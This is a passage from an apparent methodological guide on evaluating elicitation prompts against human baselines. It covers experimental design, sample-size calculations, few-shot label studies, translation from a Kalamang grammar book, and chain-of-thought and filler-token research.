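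Recent AI evaluations mostly recruit experts to set a high standard for models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each of them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first. Paid reading is also a practical way to bring people's knowledge closer to a model's. However, *TasteVal* takes the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. That suits a standard for models to beat, but the human effect should be a difference between averages, since one brilliant attempt is little evidence of whether a prompt helped.

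*SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments, comes closer to the human test. Experts answered questions in their own areas, then answered them again after reading background knowledge, as the models did. The change between the two rounds could measure how the background affects people's performance, but people may also improve just by thinking about a question again. To use this change for the human test, an evaluator would also want a group that answered twice without the background.

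Participants can also already know the task without the evaluator realising. Many people on Mechanical Turk have taken part in language research before, and somebody who has answered hundreds of inference questions may need no instruction at all. In another pilot, Webson and colleagues compared 29 people who said they had never taken part in such research with 67 people whose experience they hadn't checked. The newcomers did better on inference with proper instructions and much worse with misleading ones, so they seemed to follow instructions more closely. The researchers considered the pilot inconclusive, but it is a good reason to ask participants about their experience.

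### Running the experiment

Random assignment is the most important step. If people could choose whether to read a grammar note, the keener students might choose it, and they would probably have scored higher anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring people's expertise first, then randomising separately within each level of expertise to balance the groups. The paper is about trials of whether access to AI helps people, but the same design works for testing a prompt.

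People and the model should get the same instructions. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about workplace decisions, participants read the same prompt as the models, and only the answer format differed. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. Participants who weren't reading were identified with dummy scenarios that told them which button to press.

Paying people for correct answers probably raises their accuracy a little. *ChatBench* (2025) ran one pilot without such payments and another with them, and average accuracy was higher with payment in 19 of 27 comparisons. Both groups should be offered the same payment, or the evaluator may mistake extra effort for the effect of the prompt.

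The effect of an elicitation on people can depend on how much time they have. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images. Some saw the question before the image as well as after it, which told them what to look for. This raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.0% when people could look for as long as they liked, but only from 66.9% to 68.7% when the image disappeared after 80 milliseconds. An evaluator who rushed the participants would therefore have measured only about a third of the effect.

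Whether models look better than people also depends on the test conditions. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse of the image, but only 6 beat people who read the question first and took their time. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal with puzzles about who kissed or avoided whom. Its 120 participants got 85.2% right if they could reread the statement and 73.0% if they couldn't, with GPT-4 in between at 81%. A language model has the whole prompt available while it answers, so it is probably fairer to let people reread.

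Placebo text for the comparison group should match the real intervention in layout as well as length, because the missing question mark in the null prompts may have mattered more than the irrelevant sentence. If the real prompt ends with a question and an answer box, the placebo should too. A third group with no added text would show whether the placebo itself has an effect.

The questions must be hard enough that a prompt can improve people's accuracy. If people already get 97% right, the largest possible gain is three percentage points. Webson and colleagues deliberately chose easy items because they wanted to know which task people were doing, but these are a poor choice for measuring how much a prompt helps. A small pilot can find questions that people get right about half the time, and the model should then answer the same questions.

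Online participants may also paste the questions into a chatbot, and then the experiment measures a second model instead of people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who run trials of AI's effect on people, and describe in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) how the spread of AI tools makes it harder to keep a comparison group from using them. Supervised sessions would make it harder for participants to use a chatbot, and activity logs can help detect it.

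Readers can't judge any of this unless the evaluator reports it. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of questions about images, and 52 had no human baseline. About 28 more gave a human score but not the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, evaluators should report the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any important differences from the model's test. A report on the human test should also include the exact text each group saw.

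### How many responses it takes

Small effects need large samples. Suppose people answer 50% of the questions correctly with the placebo, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 55%. The usual formula for the number of responses in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.50 and 0.55. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the study's power). So

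n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The evaluator needs about 1,560 responses in each group, or 3,120 in total. Larger effects are much easier to detect:

| Rise in accuracy | Responses per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| 50% to 75% | about 55 |

The formula assumes independent responses, but 20 answers from one person aren't independent, because a person who does well on one question tends to do well on the others. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator must multiply the number of responses by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, which gives about 4,500 responses from roughly 225 people in each group. This is still much cheaper than recruiting 1,560 people to answer one question each.

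*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the 1,560 to about 2,650. Most trials are much smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups and scores one right-or-wrong answer from each person has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75%, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

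### A non-significant result is not zero

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 responses per group, and people get 50 right with the placebo and 55 right with the prompt. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +19 percentage points, so the prompt may do nothing or may help people a lot. If the true rise is five points, a study of this size will miss it about 89% of the time.

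Sample size matters more for the human test than for most experiments, because an evaluator who reads every non-significant result as a sign of latent ability will find such signs more often in smaller studies. With five participants, almost any prompt would seem to elicit latent ability.

An evaluator can use an equivalence test to support a claim that a prompt doesn't help people. The evaluator decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say five points, and concludes that there is no meaningful effect only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. If the interval is wider than that, the effect on people is unknown. If the true effect is zero and people get about half the questions right, the test needs about 1,710 responses per group for 80% power. In their study of models, Webson and Pavlick noted that the lack of a significant difference doesn't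 prove there is none, and based their argument on how small the differences were.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for small studies of how AI helps people, and that these studies should instead describe how people's behaviour changes. A description can't establish that the human effect is zero, but it can explain a result that the scores alone don't explain. Comments from Webson and colleagues' students showed that the students had worked out the inference task for themselves. An evaluator could learn as much by asking ten people to think aloud while they read the prompt.

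## Few-shot prompting with examples and reference material

Solved examples can show a model which task the evaluator wants, teach it something it needs for the task, or both. People can benefit in the same ways, so the human test alone doesn't show which effect raised a model's score. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by putting wrong labels on the examples and by giving models reference books for languages that rarely appear in their training data.

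### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to label film reviews as positive or negative. The prompt lists labeled examples, such as "I laughed the whole way through" (*positive*) and "I left after twenty minutes" (*negative*), and ends with the review to be labeled. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) divide prompts like this into four parts in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*.

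| Part | In the film-review prompt | Would it help a person? | Does it add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | A one-word label follows each review | Only if nobody has explained the task | Yes, specification |
| Set of labels | *Positive* and *negative*, not one to five stars | Only if nobody has listed the labels | Yes, specification |
| Kind of input | Film reviews in everyday English | Hardly, because the review under test shows the same thing | Very little |
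| Mapping from input to label | Praise goes with *positive* | Only if the person doesn't know the rule | Yes, for a receiver that doesn't know the rule |

The mapping from inputs to labels is the hardest part to classify. Most people who see *positive* and *negative* after film reviews can guess the rule, so they learn nothing new from correct labels. If the labels were A and B, people would need the examples to find out which letter means praise. The mapping would then be specification, because they could already recognise praise. But if the examples paired words in an unfamiliar language with their English meanings, the mapping would be task knowledge.

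### Reynolds and McDonell's translation experiment

When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, the model consistently did better with more examples, and many people concluded that it was learning the tasks from them. Reynolds and McDonell believed the examples mainly helped GPT-3 locate a task it had already learned. If so, a prompt without examples should work about as well, as long as it makes the task equally clear. They tested this on French-to-English translation.

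They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's translation with a human one (the reference). BLEU counts how many of the machine's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. The formula is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the proportion of single words that match, p₂ the proportion of two-word sequences, and so on. B is a penalty for translations that are too short and equals 1 otherwise.

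Suppose the reference is "The cat is asleep on the sofa" and the machine writes "The cat is sleeping on the sofa". The machine's sentence matches the reference on 6 of 7 words, 4 of 6 two-word sequences, 2 of 5 three-word sequences, and none of the 4 four-word sequences. This good translation would score zero by itself, so researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before they apply the formula.

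Reynolds and McDonell reran OpenAI's prompt format and compared it with a "simple colon" prompt, which has "French:" and the French sentence on one line and "English:" on the next.

| Model and prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Larger model, simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Smaller model, OpenAI's format | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
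| Smaller model, simple colon | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |

On the larger model, the simple colon prompt scored 33.3 without examples, compared with 27.9 for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the simple colon prompt made almost no difference, and adding one made the translations worse. GPT-3 seemed to treat a single example as the start of a story and carried the example's meaning into the next sentence.

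Many of the low scores without examples occurred because GPT-3 didn't attempt to translate. Instead, it would write another French sentence or print a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in the answer. An average BLEU score doesn't distinguish bad translations from missing ones, so Reynolds and McDonell recommended reporting benchmark scores with and without these failures. They expected the scores with 0 and 64 examples to be much closer once the failures were removed, but they didn't do the calculation.

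The experiment covers only one task, which favours Reynolds and McDonell's claim because GPT-3's training data included a lot of French. The result was also weaker on the smaller model, where the simple colon prompt without examples scored slightly below OpenAI's format with ten examples, though a prompt about an expert translator beat both. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, still above 33.3. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run that many examples, and most of their reruns scored below OpenAI's published figures, so it isn't clear how much the extra examples would have helped.

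### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, using 26 datasets and six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model no examples, 16 examples with correct labels, or 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. With random labels, "I left after twenty minutes" was as likely to be labeled *positive* as *negative*, so the labels contained no information about how inputs map to labels.

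Nearly all the models performed 0 to 5 percentage points worse with random labels in the examples than with correct ones. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Most models therefore kept most of their gain from the examples, even though the examples no longer showed them how to answer.

The other parts of the prompt usually mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example inputs with random sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model picked the most probable label for each input, but by no more than 2 points when it picked the label that made the input most probable. When the examples didn't pair inputs with labels, they were about as useful as no examples, or worse.

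Models do worse when the inputs in their examples are unrelated to the task, whereas a person would hardly need to see other film reviews before judging one. Min and colleagues suggest that familiar text makes the task more like the text prediction the model was trained to do. If so, the gain from related inputs is latent ability, and the human test would classify it correctly.

An evaluator can use random labels as a control without testing any people. If a model does just as well with them, the correct labels weren't the source of its gain. However, the loss from random labels varies a lot around the average. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalysed the experiments and found that the correctness of the labels affected performance in some settings but not others. Random labels are also a mild test, since about half will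 be right by chance when there are only two options. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly ten points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model can use examples. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in training. This depends only on the inputs and the labels, not on which label goes with which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels using the example pairs.

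The researchers tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of labels. Correct labels allow both recognition and learning, while random labels allow only recognition. For the third kind, which measures learning, they replaced the labels with numbers and removed the task instructions. They also reassigned the numbers for every test question, because models tend to associate 0 with *negative*.

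With random labels, performance was about the same for large and small models and for few and many examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With numbers as labels, adding examples helped large models a lot but small ones only a little. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with ordinary labels. The performance gap between correct and random labels also grew with model size. Min and colleagues had mostly used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, which probably explains why they found that randomizing the labels had so little effect.

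Task learning, as Pan and colleagues use the term, is still mostly specification in the sense used here. A model that learns that 1 means a good review has learned a code, but it may already have been able to recognise good reviews. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be connecting the new labels to concepts from training, which would be an advanced kind of task recognition.

Reversed labels are a harder test because the model must label a good review *negative*. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) examined both reversed and meaningless labels. Pan and colleagues report that its results were similar to their own, and that it also found that training models to follow instructions strengthened their existing associations more than their ability to learn new mappings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023)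 concluded that models can learn completely new tasks from examples, but that no number of examples fully overcomes the associations learned in training.

More recent studies disagree about how hard it is for models to learn reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models can't. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn them on tasks about understanding a passage. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed far more examples to reverse its labels than to take on a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that models did very poorly when they saw the examples only in a prompt, and much better after fine-tuning.

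The task and the number of examples matter, so an evaluator can't assume that a current model will ignore the labels just because GPT-J mostly did. Repeating the random-label comparison for each new model is safer.

### Ambiguous tasks for people and models

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and models the same few-shot prompts. Each sentence in the prompts had two features that could decide its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so the label X could refer to either.

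In one experiment, participants saw two labelled sentences, one X and one Y, and had to label a third. Either of two features could determine the label, and the examples never showed which one did. People got about half the answers right on most of the tasks when the instructions didn't identify the feature. When the instructions named it, people scored 100% on all but one of the six tasks, and the best OpenAI models came close.

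People already knew what an animal is, but the two examples left two equally plausible rules. The instructions named the right one, and this one bit of specification was enough to take people from guessing to nearly perfect scores. The only exception was a task about whether the sentence contained a negation, which people solved without being told the rule, perhaps because the word "not" stands out.

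Examples can supply the same bit. At the start there are four possible rules, because either feature could matter and X could mean that that feature is present or absent. The first example rules out two of them. If the features vary independently, each further example has a 50% chance of showing which of the remaining two is right. After five examples, the chance that the task is still ambiguous is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

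Tamkin and colleagues tested this with sequences of 20 sentences, revealing the correct label after each answer. People did worse than an ideal reasoner would, and significantly worse than the best OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. The researchers didn't think the participants were careless, but some may have become tired or distracted. An evaluator who used too few examples, or tired participants, could therefore underestimate how much information the examples contain.

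### Translating from a grammar book

A grammar book can give a model much more than a specification. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues tested translation between English and Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua. Kalamang barely appears on the internet, so models can't have learned much of it in training. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials as a grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences.

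The benchmark uses chrF, which also compares a translation with a reference but counts matching sequences of characters instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending can earn partial credit. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for translation into Kalamang. The best of the original models scored 45.8, and a linguist who didn't speak the language scored 57.0 with the same materials. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1 with the whole book in its prompt. Shaw and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without any materials and 58.2 with the grammar and sentence pairs.

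Even a score of 17.4 doesn't mean that the model knew some Kalamang, because unrelated texts share some letters and a model can copy names. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, give an example from a small model they trained. The correct translation was "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". The model wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without reference material and "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with it.

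The linguist's score alone doesn't give the human effect, because nobody seems to have measured how well the linguist did without the book. But without it, somebody who knows no Kalamang could do little more than copy the names, so the effect must be large. The human test would therefore correctly indicate that the materials added information.

The comparison between the linguist and the models is less certain. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and that the linguist may have learned from earlier test questions. The human translator in the Gemini study also rated the model's translations and their own. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, say that Gemini didn't match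 the human, which conflicts with the chrF scores above. The ratings may explain the disagreement.

### Whether the explanations or the sentences helped

Aycock and colleagues separated the Kalamang book's example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than 1.5 Pro, either the whole book or only one of the two parts. The scores are in chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for words and their order.

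| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The sentences and word pairs make up less than a fifth of the book, but they produced most of the gain in translation into Kalamang and all of the gain into English. The explanations alone doubled the score, but Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The many Kalamang words in the explanations are enough to account for their contribution, without the grammar.

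Later results are mostly consistent with this. Šnajdr and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, leaving out one kind of material each time. A copy trained on everything scored 34.6 chrF translating from English to Kalamang. The score fell to 33.2 without the grammar, 27.3 without the sentences, and 26.3 without the dictionary. Shaw and colleagues also describe a study of 16 languages in which GPT-4 Turbo usually did better with only a dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full grammar book.

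Models can still follow some grammatical rules. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages, so that no model could have seen them before, and gave GPT-5 rules for word order and a vocabulary list but no translated sentences. GPT-5 was almost always right when the grammar was very small and the sentences were short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules needed to model a human language. Petty and colleagues also found that measures such as BLEU and chrF++ made the translations look much more accurate than they were. The Kalamang scores may therefore overstate accuracy too.

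These results are a problem for the human test if explanations help people more than they help models. Aycock and colleagues note that people usually learn to solve problems better from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the rules on their own. Suppose an evaluator adds the grammatical explanations to a prompt that already contains the sentences, and the model improves slightly because it has seen a few more words. If people improve because they understand the grammar, the evaluator will correctly conclude that the explanations added information, but may wrongly attribute the model's improvement to the grammar instead of the extra words.

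There is little evidence on how people use such a book. Shaw and colleagues gave one linguist a dictionary and a full grammar of Kanuri, a language spoken mainly in northeast Nigeria, and asked them to translate 102 English sentences into it. The linguist scored 19.3 chrF, compared with 17.7 for GPT-4.1 with the same materials and 19.2 for GPT-4.1 with the dictionary and sentence pairs. Judgments of whether the translations kept the original meaning showed no clear difference either. One linguist is too few to say how much grammatical explanations help people in general.

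How much a model gets from the same text also depends on its training. Šnajdr and colleagues used a model whose score rose from 14.7 to 25.6 with the reference material, before any extra training. After they trained it to translate other languages with similar materials, the reference material raised its score from 16.9 to 34.6. The training included no Kalamang, so most of the improvement came from using the material better. In terms of usable information, the training changed the model's predictive family while the text stayed the same.

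### What the human test says about examples

We can now compare three few-shot prompts that would each raise a model's score.

| Examples in the prompt | Likely effect on people | Verdict of the human test | Source of the model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of an invented language with their meanings | Large | Added information | Task knowledge |
| Film reviews with *positive* and *negative*, after full instructions | Close to zero | Unlocked latent ability | Mostly familiar format and text |
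| Sentences labelled X and Y, without instructions | Large | Added information | Specification |

All three verdicts are correct, but the human test gives the same verdict for the invented language as for X and Y. A model couldn't have translated the words without the vocabulary, but it could probably recognise animals before it was told that X means "contains an animal". An evaluator who takes "added information" to mean that the model lacked the ability will draw a false conclusion about X and Y. This could be a serious mistake for a dangerous task, because anyone who knows what they want can write a specification.

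Giving full instructions first, as suggested earlier, would separate these cases. The scores below are invented.

| Task | Instructions | Score with random labels | Score with correct labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled X and Y | None | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Sentences labelled X and Y | Full | 95 | 96 | 1 |
| Invented vocabulary | None | 5 | 60 | 55 |
| Invented vocabulary | Full | 5 | 62 | 57 |

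In the first task, correct labels add almost nothing once the model has full instructions, so the labels were only specifying the task. In the second task, full instructions barely change the value of correct labels, because telling the model to translate doesn't tell it what the words mean. The instructions must not contain task knowledge, because that would hide the effect of the examples.

When testing people, it is probably better to compare correctly labelled examples with unlabelled ones than with randomly labelled ones. A participant who sees "I left after twenty minutes" marked *positive* may look for a hidden rule, much as some students in Webson and colleagues' pilot reinterpreted instructions that didn't seem to fit. Random labels could then lower people's scores and make the correct examples look more informative than they are.

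Some tasks will still be hard to classify. Suppose the invented rule is "count the vowels and multiply by three", and the prompt shows it only through examples. The rule could count as specification, because it defines the calculation the evaluator wants, or as task knowledge, because it is the method for getting the answer. A practical test is whether one short instruction could replace all the examples. One could for the vowel rule, so the model only needed to know which of its existing abilities to use, but no short instruction could replace a Kalamang dictionary.

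## Chain-of-thought prompting

A worked example can teach a model a method, but a model may also do better just because it writes out its working before it answers. Evaluators commonly elicit this written working, or chain-of-thought, by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or by putting solved examples in the prompt with all the working shown. Solved examples can contain the method for a particular question, which the instruction can't do because it is the same for every question. Both approaches also make the model think more, and the human test can misclassify this as added information, as it did with "Take your time".

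### The bare instruction and the worked solution

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote a prompt containing worked solutions to eight maths problems. One problem asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 11. Theirs first showed that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, adding the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models.

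A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the eight solutions with one sentence. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
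| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

On MultiArith, the worked solutions raised the score by 75 points and the bare instruction by 61. A method in the solutions might explain this 14-point difference and the 8-point difference on GSM8K. But some of the difference probably comes from specification, because the worked solutions show the model where to begin and when to stop. After the bare instruction, the model sometimes reached the right answer, kept going and changed it to a wrong one, or rephrased the question without starting to solve it.

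Other results also suggest that the solutions taught the models little mathematics. Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for almost all their maths benchmarks, and solutions written by three different people all helped. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which examples with wrong reasoning still helped, much as Min and colleagues' examples helped despite their random labels.

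The wording of the bare instruction matters mainly because some wordings get the model to write steps and others don't. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 wordings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77.3%, nearly as high as the full sentence. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and a remark about a good restaurant nearby scored 17.5%, about the same as no instruction at all. Nobody would expect the word "First," to help a person with arithmetic, so by the human test this gain counts as latent ability, which seems right.

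A careless baseline can make a bare instruction look much more effective than it is. Kojima and colleagues tried two ways of asking for the final answer, the second of which was "The answer is". On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with the first wording and 54.3% with the second when it didn't reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 54.8% and 52.3%. The instruction to reason therefore seems to add 42 points with the first wording and subtract 2 with the second. Guessing should score about 50%, so the model that scored 12.7% was probably failing to answer in the expected form, and most of the 42 points probably came from fixing that. On MultiArith, the gain was large with both wordings (61 and 57 points).

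### Why written steps help a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a model with 50 layers can do at most 50 steps in sequence in a single pass. A longer prompt lets it do more work in parallel, but doesn't add steps to the sequence. When the model writes a token and reads it back, it gets another pass and can continue from where it left off. If it writes 200 tokens before the answer, it has about 200 passes, one after another.

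Li and colleagues turned this into a theorem by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple operations such as AND and NOT. A transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* operations can solve. Without intermediate steps, it can solve only problems that break up into many small calculations done at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that transformers become more powerful on sequential problems when the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, but gain little when it grows only with the logarithm of that length.

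*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in small transformers. The hardest task amounts to following an object through a series of rotations, where the order matters and the object has 60 possible orientations. Without written steps, a two-layer model could track about 8 rotations, a four-layer model about 30, and an eight-layer model about 110. Models trained to write down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for random guessing.

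The written steps contain nothing that the question didn't already imply. They are like the intermediate results a person jots down during a long multiplication. In terms of usable information, writing them enlarges the set of rules the model can apply to the question.

Wei and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of this computation from that of the prompt's content. They kept the worked solutions but moved the working after the answer, so the model had to answer before it reasoned. It scored about the same as with no working. Having the method in the prompt therefore isn't enough, though the method may still have been useful, since a model may need both a method and the chance to work through it before answering.

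### Dots in place of steps

Researchers can also test the effect of extra computation alone by replacing the written steps with filler, such as a row of dots. The model still processes extra tokens before its answer, but those tokens don't state any intermediate results.

Early results were negative. Wei and colleagues had their models write dots in place of each equation, and scores stayed near the baseline. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises two other studies in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than answering directly.

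Pfau and colleagues then found a task where dots do help. Given a list of items made of digits, the model must determine whether any three sum to zero modulo 10. A small transformer failed when it had to answer immediately but scored 100% when it could process a row of dots first. The dots work because the model can use each one to check a different pair of items in parallel. It learned to do this only after training on solutions that broke the problem into independent parts. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that, however many blank tokens a transformer gets, it can solve only problems that allow this kind of parallel work.

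Large models now benefit from filler without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted filler such as dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The gain was smaller on some other tasks, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

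A row of dots is almost a pure case of unlocking. It contains no information about equations or Mozart, and reading it wouldn't help a person. But the dots give the model something like a pause, and a pause does help people. So the result of the human test depends on whether the evaluator gives people the dots or a pause.

### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

If written reasoning affects models as deliberate thinking affects people, it should sometimes make models perform worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) searched the psychology literature for tasks that people do worse on after reasoning in words. They then gave versions of six of these tasks to models with and without chain-of-thought.

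| Task | What made people worse | Effect of chain-of-thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters fits the hidden pattern of earlier strings | Putting the pattern into words | Mostly worse |
| Pick out a face seen earlier | Describing the face first | Worse |
| Learn the classes of ten vehicles, where the obvious rule has exceptions | Explaining why each vehicle belongs to its class | Much slower learning |
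| Judge whether two statements contradict each other | First explaining how both could be true | Mixed, with some large gains |
| Judge how full a second glass must be for both to spill at the same tilt | Reasoning in words instead of imagining the movement | No clear change |
| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features | Deliberating instead of doing something else | Mostly better |

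The letter strings came from 100 artificial grammars, each a small set of rules about which letter may follow which. Each problem gave the model 15 valid strings and a new one to classify. In half the problems, a single changed letter made the new string invalid. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought. In one failure, it wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, though nine of the fifteen were shorter, and rejected a valid string because it had six. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. Other differences between the models may explain part of that gap, but GPT-4o also fell to 62.5% on the same subset when it reasoned. Unlike GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't get worse with chain-of-thought.

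In the original experiment with faces, people watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to identify the robber. Of those who first wrote a description, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others. Liu and colleagues gave models a photo-like image of a face and five candidates who all matched the same description. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, although one model's drop was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

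Each vehicle had a license plate that identified it exactly and one feature, such as whether it drives on glaciers, that predicted its class correctly 80% of the time. Models got feedback after each guess and went through the list up to 15 times. Without reasoning, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get the whole list right. With reasoning, it needed 12.5, because it kept relying on the imperfect feature and its accuracy stayed at about 80%. People who explained their answers had made a similar mistake.

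Liu and colleagues suggest that the trouble in these tasks comes from language, which people and models share. Words describe faces and complicated letter patterns poorly, and explaining something in words encourages people to look for simple, general rules.

The researchers explain the other three tasks by differences between people and models. The people who judged contradictions had no training in logic, while models have read a great deal of it, and chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from about 52% to 94% on two of the three sets of statements. People can judge the tilting glasses by imagining that they are holding them, but models have no experience of movement, so they scored between 31% and 42% with or without chain of thought. In the apartment task, people had four seconds to read each of 48 statements and couldn't remember them all. The models had over six times as many statements,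 but could look back at every one. The researchers also changed the tasks to suit models, and they say this may have removed the harm.

Even so, the psychology literature was useful for finding tasks where chain-of-thought lowers performance. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain-of-thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50.

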